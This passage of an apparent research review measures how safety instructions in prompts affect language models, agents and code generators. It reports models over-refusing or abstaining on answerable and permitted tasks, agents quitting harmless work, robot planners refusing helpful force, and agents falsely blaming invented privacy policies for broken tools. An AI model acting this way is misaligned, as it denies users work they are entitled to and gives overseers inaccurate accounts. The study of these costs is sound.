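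GPT-5 mini lost many right answers because it abstained on many questions it could have answered. Zong and colleagues made the models guess on the questions they had skipped, and found that the instruction had suppressed about 53% of GPT-5 mini's right answers and 16% of Gemini's, whereas an ideal instruction would suppress only wrong answers.

Other experiments suggest that abstention often has little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false logic questions, which lowered the accuracy of three models by an average of 19.8 points. The models chose a meaningless third option, such as "Cerulean", almost as often. When the researchers removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right.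 Guessing would give 50%, so a model would score 66% if it knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option had little effect.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of inviting models to abstain from the effect of stating a penalty. Moon told 12 versions of small open-weight models to answer only if they were at least 75% likely to be right, and they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% then changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although it should have made the models much more selective.

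These models would have gotten between 35% and 61% of the questions right if they had answered them all, so abstaining on nine in ten was excessive at the 50% threshold. A separate program that used the models' own confidence, corrected against known answers, answered 46% of the questions at that threshold and got 71% of those right. Larger models respond more to the stated penalty. The four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often at the higher penalties.

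If the prompt gives no confidence threshold for answering, the model applies its own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula above, that is the right threshold if a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. A developer whose users would accept a rough guess will find such a model too cautious.

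Permission to abstain doesn't reliably prevent invented answers either. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up species of microbe and told them they could reply "NA". The models still invented an answer 33.6% of the time, with individual models' rates ranging from 0.5% to 92%.

Some safety clauses combine an abstention instruction with a refusal condition. The one-sentence prompt that Dherin and colleagues tested has both a refusal condition and an instruction to admit uncertainties, so their experiment can't show which one caused the rise in over-refusal.

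### Extra tokens and time

A safety clause can add tokens through its own text, any reasoning about whether it applies, and a longer answer. Providers usually charge several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads, so the reasoning and the longer answer cost more per token than the clause.

Prompt caching makes the clause itself even cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with exactly the same text. The table uses invented but plausible numbers and assumes that, compared with a read token, a written token costs five times as much and a cached token a tenth as much.

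| Source of extra tokens | Tokens per request | Cost without caching, in read tokens | Cost with caching, in read tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clause | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Reasoning about the clause | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| A disclaimer in the answer | 30 | 150 | 150 |

Caching reduces the clause's share of the added cost from about 7% to less than 1%. In the earlier example, a 50-token instruction in a 20-step task is billed as about 145 read tokens instead of 1,000, ignoring any fee for storing the text. The saving disappears if the clause comes after text that changes, as the closing reminder in Self-Reminder does. Editing a clause near the start of a prompt also makes the provider reprocess everything after it.

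A model processes a prompt's tokens largely in parallel but usually writes its answer one token at a time. *SafeRI* (2026) measured 32.7 tokens per second for an unmodified model that handles images and text. At that speed, a 30-token disclaimer adds about 0.9 seconds. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) reports the time to the first token separately from the number of tokens written and the time spent writing them, so readers can tell a slow start from a long answer.

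There seems to be no controlled measurement of how much extra reasoning an ordinary safety clause causes. A prompt that makes the model check a draft against its rules, like the one Wu and colleagues tested, must add some. *ReasAlign* (2026) trained a model to reason about hidden malicious instructions and found higher token use in most of its tests, but it studied training rather than an instruction in a prompt.

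Measurements of separate safety checks give a sense of scale:

- Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four checks on an agent's stored memories using harmless conversations. They added between 0% and 3.0% to token use individually and 4.5% together, with no detectable loss of accuracy. The experiment could have missed a loss of a few points.
- The filters in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) added a median of 61 milliseconds to replies that take a model 300 to 2,000 milliseconds, or between 3% and 20%.

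A cautionary instruction needs no additional program or model call, so its fixed overhead should usually be smaller than that of a check that calls a model. But the total overhead could still be larger if the instruction leads the model to write more reasoning and warnings.

A safety clause that makes a model refuse harmless requests can reduce both average response length and average response time, because refusals are usually short. *SafeRI* attributes the lower latency in its tests mainly to shorter responses and warns that this reflects its safety-oriented test data. *ReasAlign* avoids the problem by counting tokens only on tasks that the model completed. Tests of a safety clause could similarly compare token counts on tasks that succeed both with and without the clause, and report refusals separately.

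### Judges that favor long or confident answers

When a language model grades the answers, the way it scores them can make a cautionary instruction look more or less harmful than it is. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives an example from WildBench, a test that uses real user conversations and a 10-point scale. An answer that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score about two points lower than an answer with factual errors, so an instruction to abstain could lower a model's score even if it made the model more reliable.

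Length can bias the score in the other direction. The same paper notes that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. If a clause makes answers vaguer but also longer, a judge that rewards length may give them the same score. A judge may also score equally useful answers lower for their guarded tone, which is one possible reason for Mistral 7B's lower MT-Bench score.

A researcher could test for this by deleting the disclaimers and referrals from the answers and having the judge grade them again. If the score gap between the two prompts closes, the added wording caused it. If it remains, the rest of the answer got worse. Grading correctness separately from style and collecting a sample of human ratings would also help.

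Abstentions are hard to count because models often abstain without saying so at the start. In Moon's experiment, when the prompt didn't offer "I abstain" as a reply, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence and another 7.7% abstained less openly. A program that checked only the first sentence would have missed more than a third of the abstentions. Moon's language-model grader agreed with human labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, and a program using fixed rules agreed on 83.8%.

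## What do safety instructions cost agents that use tools?

An agent reads the task, then calls tools such as a calendar or a file system in a loop, using each result to choose its next action, until it declares the task finished. A safety instruction can affect every step of this loop, rather than a single answer as in a chat model, and one bad decision can leave the whole task undone.

Suppose a safety clause adds a 1% chance at each step that the agent stops for no good reason. On one-step tasks, the agent then fails 1% of the tasks it would otherwise complete, a loss few experiments could detect. On 20-step tasks, it avoids such a stop only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. In general, if the chance of stopping is s at each of n steps, the agent fails a fraction 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ of the tasks it would otherwise complete. The loss is smaller if the clause affects only a few steps, such as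 deleting a file.

### How a clause can make an agent fail

A user might ask an agent to "move last year's invoices to the archive and email the total to our accountant." A safety clause could spoil this task in at least four ways.

| What the agent does | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | It declines to open financial records | The task fails at once |
| Stops to ask | It asks whether it may send the email | The task fails if nobody replies, and is delayed otherwise |
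| Avoids a needed tool | It reports the total but never sends the email | The task fails, although the final message may look like a success |
| Runs out of steps | It rereads every invoice before moving it | The task fails late, after using many tokens |

A success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures, although they matter differently to a user. Whether extra steps count as a failure depends on the experiment, as it does with a pause for confirmation. If a clause makes a 20-step task take 30 steps, the success rate stays the same under a 100-step limit but falls to zero under a 25-step limit.

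### LPS-Bench's test on harmless tasks

In *LPS-Bench*, Chen and colleagues directly tested whether safety instructions reduce agents' performance. They took 56 of their risky tasks, eight from each of seven areas such as web browsing, office work and coding, and removed the risk while keeping the tools and workflow the same. Each task had an explicit criterion for completion. They also used 20 tasks from MCP-Bench, in which agents call tools through a common standard for connecting models to other software. Four open-weight models worked on both sets with the original system prompt and with a "safety-aware" prompt that describes common attacks.

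| Model | 56 tasks, original prompt | 56 tasks, safety prompt | Change in points | Change in tasks | MCP-Bench score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4% | 21.4% | −8.9 | −5 | 0.469 → 0.441 | −0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.1% | 51.8% | −5.4 | −3 | 0.585 → 0.570 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.6% | 44.6% | 0.0 | 0 | 0.547 → 0.563 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.7% | 64.3% | +3.6 | +2 | 0.652 → 0.642 | −0.010 |

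The largest change, 8.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, is a drop from 17 completed tasks to 12. The totals don't show how many tasks changed in each direction. The evidence for a real effect would be strongest if five tasks failed only with the safety prompt and none failed only without it. The exact McNemar test would then give a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the mid-p variant would give about 0.03. But the models ran at temperature 1, so some tasks probably changed in the other direction by chance. If eight tasks failed only with the safety prompt and three failed only without it, the exact p-value would be about 0.23.

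Across all four models, successes fell from 108 to 102 out of 224 attempts, or 2.7 percentage points. If 20% of the attempts changed outcome between prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point gain to an 8.5-point loss. The uncertainty is actually larger, because all four models worked on the same 56 tasks. Both Llama models did worse on both sets of tasks, which is weak evidence of a small real drop for them. The Qwen results show no pattern.

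A larger benchmark would help only somewhat. *AgentDojo* (2024), which tests whether agents resist malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, has 97 user tasks. If 20% of those tasks changed outcome between prompts, running each task once per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 12 percentage points. With 56 tasks, the drop would have to be about 16 points.

The choice of prompt also limits what the LPS-Bench test can show. The safety-aware prompt, which is meant for malicious users, tells the agent to end a task if repeated attempts bring no improvement. This could make a weak model give up on a hard but harmless task. Chen and colleagues wrote a second prompt, for ambiguous requests, that tells the agent to pause for human confirmation. It seems more likely to interrupt ordinary work, but they didn't measure its effect on the harmless tasks. They also left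 out the seven commercial models from their main experiment.

### Telling an agent when to quit

ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, has 144 tasks for agents that control bank accounts, medical records, smart locks and other sensitive systems. A language model simulates the tools, so mistakes cause no real harm. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. Another language model scores each attempt for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

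*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) used ToolEmu to test quitting instructions on 12 models. One instruction allowed the agent to quit. A stricter one required it to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. In one task, a user wanted to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. With the original prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. Under the strict instruction, it stopped and asked which address to use.

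The table shows the effect of the strict instruction on six of the models.

| Model | Tasks on which it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 0.88 → 1.55 | 1.03 → 0.88 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |

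Over all 12 models, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The helpfulness average includes several models that almost never quit, and an instruction that a model ignores can't reduce its helpfulness much. Among the five models that quit on more than a quarter of the tasks, helpfulness fell by an average of 0.15 points. GPT-4o's fell by 0.31, over a quarter of its score. If the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 1 point, the standard error for each model is about 0.08, so GPT-4o's loss is well beyond chance, but the other losses in the table could be noise.

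Claude 4 Sonnet quit on 72% of the tasks but lost almost no helpfulness, probably largely because of how helpfulness was scored. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that ToolEmu's original instructions essentially tell graders to judge helpfulness by whether the agent completed the task safely. An agent that sends money to a guessed address therefore scores low on helpfulness as well as safety, so quitting instead would lower its helpfulness score very little.

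Plaut removed the references to safety from the helpfulness instructions. These are typical scores under the revised version:

| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Points out what is missing and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Completes the task directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Gathers information with its tools, then acts | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4o mini scored 0.94 for helpfulness in Bonagiri and colleagues' experiment without a quitting instruction, and 2.44 in Plaut's. Both experiments used Qwen3 32B as the judge but simulated the tools with different models, so differences in scoring may not explain the whole gap. On Plaut's scale, an agent that switched from acting unsafely to asking a clear question on 72% of the tasks would lose about 0.7 points of helpfulness. If it refused those tasks completely instead, it would lose about 2.2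 points. The 0.015-point loss for Claude 4 Sonnet depends heavily on the original scoring.

The last row of the table matters to developers because it combines full safety with full helpfulness. Plaut's comparison of models suggests that better agents often come close to this. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same for helpfulness, 2.55, but only 1.58 for safety. Telling agents to look for the missing information first might therefore reduce helpfulness less than telling them to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues' full instruction included an exception for cases where the agent could safely learn more.

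Nearly every ToolEmu task contains a trap, so quitting is often right. The experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent quit on an ordinary task, where quitting has no benefit.

### How a score can turn a cost into a gain

Many agent benchmarks use tasks with a hidden danger and count an attempt as successful only if the agent completes the task safely. On such a benchmark, a safety instruction can raise the score while making the agent less able to finish its work.

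*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) sorts attempts into four groups according to whether the agent succeeded and whether it stayed safe. The following table applies these groups to an invented set of 100 risky tasks.

| Outcome | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded safely | 50 | 56 |
| Succeeded unsafely | 30 | 3 |
| Failed safely, including by stopping | 15 | 40 |
| Failed unsafely | 5 | 1 |
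| **Score: all successes** | **80** | **59** |
| **Score: safe successes only** | **50** | **56** |
| **Score: anything safe** | **65** | **96** |

Suppose the clause leads the agent to find a safe method for 12 tasks it used to complete unsafely, and to abandon 6 it used to complete safely. The safe-success score rises by 6. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the clause improved performance, although the agent now abandons 12% of the tasks it used to complete safely. The score rises whenever the clause fixes more tasks than it spoils, so the result depends on how many tasks involve a danger. On tasks that involve none, the clause can only cause losses.

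*BARC-Bench* (2026) uses the most forgiving rule. An agent passes an attempt by completing the task safely or by deferring, and passes the task if none of its five attempts violates a safety boundary. *BARC-Bench* is meant to measure how often agents are unsafe, and it states that deferral is not task completion. But an agent that deferred every time would score 100%. Requiring five safe attempts also magnifies the benefit of caution. If a safety instruction cut the chance of a violation from 10% to 5% per attempt, the share of tasks passed would rise from 59% to 77%, whether or not the agent finished any of them.

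The same problem appears in a real experiment with a separate safety check on the agent's actions. *OSGuard* (2026) added risks to desktop computer tasks that an agent could already complete. With the check, safe successes stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%, and 4.4% of attempts ended early after retries. These percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, in which case the whole change is two tasks. The agent therefore finished 4.4% fewer tasks, which the safe-success rate doesn't reflect. That may be a good trade, but readers can see it only because the benchmark reports the outcomes separately. *AgentBoundary* (2026) also reports task success, unsafe behavior and over-refusal separately.

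*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of scoring to more recent models. It paired risky tasks with "safe twins", closely matched tasks that the rules permit. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 95% of the safe twins, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% and Mistral Large 3 completed 62%. Their over-refusal rates were 6%, 16% and 32%, respectively. For Llama 3.3 70B, the completion and over-refusal rates add up to 107%, so they can't be shares of the same attempts.

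These figures show that some capable agents still turn down many permitted tasks, but not how much of that comes from instructions. Every agent's system prompt told it to follow the applicable policies, never expose sensitive information and ask for clarification when needed, and Asif and colleagues ran no comparison without those instructions. Running the safe twins with and without the instructions would measure their effect on agents far stronger than the four in the LPS-Bench test.

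### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

Some safety clauses rule out the easiest way to finish a task. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied such conflicts with 1,000 tasks adapted from three agent benchmarks and a set of medical scenarios. In one task, a user must reach Tokyo by 09:00, but a rule forbids air travel and the fastest train arrives five hours late. The high-pressure version stresses how urgent the trip is. The earlier MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures trade-offs between reward and ethical behavior in games, which Jiang and Tang considered too far removed from the stakes of real use.

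Their safety prompt stated the rules prominently and repeatedly in the system instructions. The table compares it with the ordinary agent prompt, in percent.

| Model and pressure | Goal success | Rule adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, low | 12.2 → 13.0 | 45.8 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, high | 11.6 → 13.6 | 32.8 → 40.9 |
| GPT-4o, low | 60.9 → 61.0 | 71.1 → 68.3 |
| GPT-4o, high | 69.0 → 62.7 | 54.5 → 51.1 |

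The prompt made Qwen3 follow the rules more often and did not reduce its success rate. It barely changed GPT-4o's success rate under low pressure but lowered it by 6.3 points under high pressure. Jiang and Tang report no confidence intervals. If all 1,000 tasks had a high-pressure version and 20% of them changed outcome, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.4 points. With half as many tasks, it would be about 2 points, and the drop would still be larger than chance usually produces.

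That drop is harder to interpret because Jiang and Tang counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to achieve it, so an agent that booked the forbidden flight could succeed. If no permitted solution existed, a well-explained refusal also counted as success. A safety prompt could therefore lower the success rate by stopping agents from taking forbidden shortcuts. That explanation fits GPT-4o poorly, because its success rate and rule adherence both fell slightly with the safety prompt under high pressure.

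### Tool failures blamed on invented policies

A safety clause can also lead an agent to give a false explanation for a failure. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) simulated 12 business tools that reported success but returned empty or unusable data, so the correct reply was that the tool had returned no usable data. Four models each handled 30 routine requests, such as looking up a contract or a stock level, under four kinds of failure, for a total of 480 runs per prompt.

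With a neutral system prompt, the models blamed a nonexistent policy in one of the 396 runs that reached a usable answer. When Singh told them to prioritize privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorized information, they did so in 15 of 380. In a typical reply, the model said that a patient's allergy history was unavailable because of privacy and security protocols.

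| Model | Invented policy, neutral prompt | Invented policy, privacy wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 117 | 4 of 120 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 96 | 3 of 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 63 | 2 of 65 |

Singh calculated that an increase of this size would occur by chance about 0.02% of the time. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but each request appears 16 times per prompt, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. A language model classified the replies and flagged 16 as containing invented policies. A person who checked those 16 without seeing the model's labels agreed on 15.

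Models invented policies mostly when requests involved sensitive subjects. Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records, which only two of the 30 requests asked for. At most 32 runs used the medical-records tool with the privacy wording, so models invented a policy in at least 28% of those runs. Requests about stock levels and transactions produced no cases.

The tool had already returned an empty or incomplete result, so privacy wasn't the reason the user got no answer, even though medical records are plausibly confidential and could fall under the new clause.

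A normal success rate would not measure this problem, because the requests could not succeed under either prompt. The harm comes later, when a user stops asking or an engineer mistakes the response for a proper refusal and doesn't repair the tool. Answers under the neutral prompt were often misleading too. In 56.6% of its usable runs, the agent presented the bad data as a real finding, for example by saying that no profile existed.

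Unusable runs may account for a larger drop in performance than invented policies. Llama 3.3 70B failed to produce a usable answer in 24 of 120 runs with the neutral prompt and 45 of 120 with the privacy wording. Most of the failures under the neutral prompt came from agents that called a broken tool repeatedly until they hit the step limit. If the privacy wording made this more common, Llama 3.3 70B lost 21 more runs to these repeated calls and only two to invented policies. This explanation is uncertain because Singh breaks down the causes only for the neutral prompt and ran each Llama test once, on hardware that doesn't give exactly repeatable results.

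### Safeguards for robots

The clearest loss of helpful actions occurs in models that plan how hard a robot should push or grip. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) showed three models pictures of a person and asked for a force plan. Three tasks were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making the first cut of an operation) and three were harmful (breaking the wrist, strangling the neck and stabbing the person). The safety instruction included Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or allow harm through inaction, and told the model to stop and give no force if it might be breaking that law.

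Xie and colleagues sent 1,800 requests. The table gives the percentage that produced a plan with more than a minimum amount of force.

| Model | Harmful tasks, without → with safeguard | Helpful tasks, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 → 0 | 31 → 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55 → 32 | 44 → 25 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 84 → 27 | 75 → 72 |
| Average | 53 → 19 | 50 → 39 |

Without the safeguard, the models produced forceful plans about as often for harmful tasks as for helpful ones. With it, they did so half as often for harmful tasks as for helpful ones. If the lack of a forceful plan counts as a refusal, the safeguard made the models better at telling the two kinds of task apart (the signal-detection measure d′ rose from about −0.1 to 0.6) and readier to refuse both (the criterion c fell from about 0 to −0.6).

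The loss varied by task. Forceful plans for the surgical cut fell from 49% to 30%, while those for the neck massage stayed at 33%. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, which counted a plan as help only if it used at least 5 units of force. Gemini's average force on helpful tasks fell from 5.1 to 3.6 units, so a gentler plan could count as no help. No robot carried out the plans, and the score doesn't show whether the forces would have been right.

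A second test asked models for the strength of a grip and counted any force above zero as a grip. With the safeguard added, harmful grips fell from 67% of requests to 1.7%, and helpful ones fell from 91% to 45%. GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grips, while Gemini's fell from 99% to 35%. Claude produced no harmful grips even without the safeguard, but adding it cut Claude's helpful grips from 73% to zero, including those for gently checking a swollen wrist or neck for a fracture.

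## Do security reminders make generated code less likely to work?

Code gives the clearest evidence of how much a safety clause reduces performance, because researchers can measure a program's usefulness and its safety separately. Functional tests run the program to check that it does what the task requires, and security tests check that attacks on it fail. The functional pass rate is the share of programs that pass the functional tests, and the correct-and-secure rate is the share that pass both. A security reminder, a safety clause telling a coding model to avoid vulnerabilities, could change either rate.

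A program can work and still be insecure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a web framework. The check worked, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames existed.

A program that does nothing is usually secure. Earlier research often hid this problem by measuring security on one set of programs and functionality on another. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested both on the same programs for four methods of making generated code more secure. The methods often removed the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, only the import statements and the function's opening line remained.

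Let F be the functional pass rate and S the share of working programs that are also secure. Then

correct-and-secure rate = F × S

A security reminder may lower F and raise S. If it lowers F by a tenth of its value, the correct-and-secure rate still rises as long as S grows by more than about a ninth. Whether the reminder hurts performance therefore depends on whether the developer measures performance by F or by the correct-and-secure rate.

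### BaxBench's three prompts

In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, models write backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server and handle requests from users. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks in six languages. The benchmark runs functional tests on each finished application and then tries real exploits against it.

BaxBench has three versions of its prompt. The first has no security reminder, the second has a generic reminder to follow security best practices, and the third names the vulnerabilities that the tests check for and explains how to avoid them. Developers could rarely write the third version in practice, but BaxBench includes it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

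In BaxBench's first tests, models generally produced fewer working programs under the third prompt. Claude Opus 4.5, a more recent model, shows the same pattern. The table uses the published results listed in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026).

| Security reminder | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
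| Generic | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Names the vulnerabilities | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The generic reminder lowered the functional pass rate by 1.5 percentage points (6 of the 392 tasks) and produced 39 more programs that both worked and were secure. The reminder that named the vulnerabilities lowered the pass rate by 5.4 points (21 tasks) and produced 49 more such programs. The specific reminder produced 15 fewer working programs than the generic one and only 10 more that both worked and were secure.

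If 10% of the tasks changed outcome between prompts, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The generic reminder's effect on working programs would then be indistinguishable from noise, while the specific reminder's effect would be more than three standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 392 tasks are 28 scenarios repeated in different frameworks. Claude Opus 4.5 used extended thinking to reason before it answered, so reasoning doesn't seem to prevent the drop in working programs.

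The two security reminders would lower a prompt optimizer's score by 1.5 or 5.4 points if it counted all working programs, but raise it by 9.9 or 12.5 points if it counted only those that were also secure.

### SusVibes: extra guidance for a coding agent

BaxBench tests applications written from scratch, but programmers often ask agents to add a feature to a large existing project. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 such requests. They used open-source projects in which a developer had written a feature with a vulnerability and later fixed the vulnerability. They removed the feature and had a language model write a request to add it back that didn't mention security. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change an average of 175.

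Most of their experiments used a generic reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. They also tested two kinds of extra guidance on Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code. In one, the agent had to choose the weaknesses most relevant to the task from a list before it wrote code. In the other, the prompt named the right type of weakness.

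| Guidance | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder only | 57.0% (106 tasks) | 11.8% (22 tasks) |
| Generic reminder, and the agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% (93 tasks) | 14.5% (27 tasks) |
| Generic reminder, and the prompt names the weakness | 55.4% (103 tasks) | 15.1% (28 tasks) |

The experiment measures only the effect of the extra guidance. It can't show whether the generic reminder makes code less likely to work, because all three prompts contained it.

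If 20% of the tasks changed outcome, the standard error would be about 3.2 points. The 7-point drop when the agent chose the weaknesses would then be slightly more than two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The 1.6-point drop when the prompt named the weakness amounts to only three tasks and could easily be chance. The gains of five and six secure programs are also small, especially since some working, secure programs stopped working when the agent chose the weaknesses.

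Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent that concentrates on security may neglect functional requirements or unusual cases. But the agent also had to read descriptions of all the weakness types in the benchmark, pick the relevant ones and save its choices in a file with a fixed format. Extra instructions can interfere with a task even when they have nothing to do with security, and the experiment had no control condition with a similar amount of extra work unrelated to security.

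The agent also picked an average of 7.2 weaknesses per task, although only about 1.1 applied, and it still missed at least a third of the right ones. It therefore tried to defend most programs against irrelevant attacks, which could easily lead to unnecessary checks.

### One sentence in the Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a security reminder can leave generated code almost as likely to work. It turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages, with three sizes of task for each vulnerability: filling in missing code, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of a project. The task descriptions cover only what the code must do, and the agent never sees the tests.

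The researchers ran four models from 2026 on all 450 tasks, with and without an added sentence asking for code that satisfies the functional requirements "while also being secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". In the table, the figures without this reminder come from subtracting the reported changes from the figures with it.

| Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
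| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |

For three of the models, the security reminder raised the correct-and-secure rate by 15.6 to 21.5 points, far more than chance could explain. The functional pass rate rose for two models and fell for two, with an average drop of 0.4 points across the four. If 15% of the tasks changed outcome, the standard error for each model would be about 1.8 points, and none of the four changes would reach two standard errors. An average drop of more than 2 or 3 points is therefore unlikely for these models and tasks, but a drop of 1 point remains possible.

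One reason security reminders do so little harm to functionality may be that some security fixes don't affect ordinary users at all. In one task, an agent had to import data from files in YAML, a common text format. Kimi K3, working without a reminder, used a reader that lets a malicious file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 used a safer reader and passed both sets. Switching to the safer reader makes the program secure without rejecting any ordinary file.

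The reminder helped most with local weaknesses such as unsafe data loading, file paths and memory errors. With it, the three models that benefited produced working and secure code about half the time on these tasks. They still rarely succeeded when security depended on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal. Fixing that kind of problem would require deciding what the program should refuse to do, and such decisions seem more likely to conflict with functional tests.

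### Eighteen requirements instead of one sentence

Farinha tested much more detailed guidance on BaxBench. Before the model wrote any code, it received requirements from a security manual, such as checking all outside input. A tool selected the requirements that seemed to apply to each task, using only the task description and no information about which vulnerabilities would be tested. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single reply, and the prompt typically included 18 requirements. In the other two runs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the requirements itself.

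Each run covered all 28 scenarios in one Python framework, either FastAPI or Flask. The table gives the number of working applications, with the number that were also secure in parentheses.

| Run | No reminder | Requirements from the manual | Vulnerabilities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, FastAPI | 26 (17) | 21 (18) | 27 (23) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 agent, FastAPI | 23 (16) | 18 (15) | 22 (20) |
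| Claude Opus 4.7 agent, Flask | 24 (18) | 19 (16) | 18 (15) |

In every run, five fewer applications worked with the requirements than without them, a drop of 18 percentage points. In the Claude Opus 4.5 run, six applications worked only without the requirements and one worked only with them. If the requirements had no effect, a split at least that uneven would have a 12.5% probability under the exact McNemar test, so this run alone is weak evidence. The three runs aren't independent because they use the same scenarios, but the same drop in all three makes chance a less likely explanation.

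The share of working applications that were secure rose, from 65% to 86% in the Claude Opus 4.5 run. But fewer applications worked, so the number that were both working and secure hardly changed. Farinha wrote the manual and designed the tool, which is a reason for some caution about the security results, but less reason to doubt the functional losses, since those count against the tool.

### When a failed test doesn't mean a worse program

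Farinha examined the six applications that Claude Opus 4.5 got right only without the requirements. With the requirements, two contained ordinary programming errors, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed, in ways many security engineers would approve of. The table lists all six and a seventh case from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026).

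| What the program does | Why the functional test fails | Is the program worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires passwords of at least 8 characters | The test registers a user with the password "pass1" | Probably not |
| Won't start with a short application secret | The benchmark supplies an 11-character secret | Probably not |
| Rejects a login request with an unexpected field | The test sends a name as well as an email address and password | Only for software that sends extra fields |
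| Rejects a request that doesn't state its content type | The test omits the content type | Only for software that omits it |
| Rejects every valid expression | Valid input fails | Yes |
| Uses a software library that isn't installed | The program doesn't run properly | Yes |
| Accepts only one language in a web header | The task lists "en-US, en; q=0.9" as valid | Yes |

In the login case, for example, the specification defines two fields for the login request, an email address and a password. The security requirements given to the model include rejecting unknown fields, which can keep attackers from slipping in extra data. But the test registers a user with a three-field record and then sends the same record to log in. The program returns an error, so the benchmark counts the whole application as broken.

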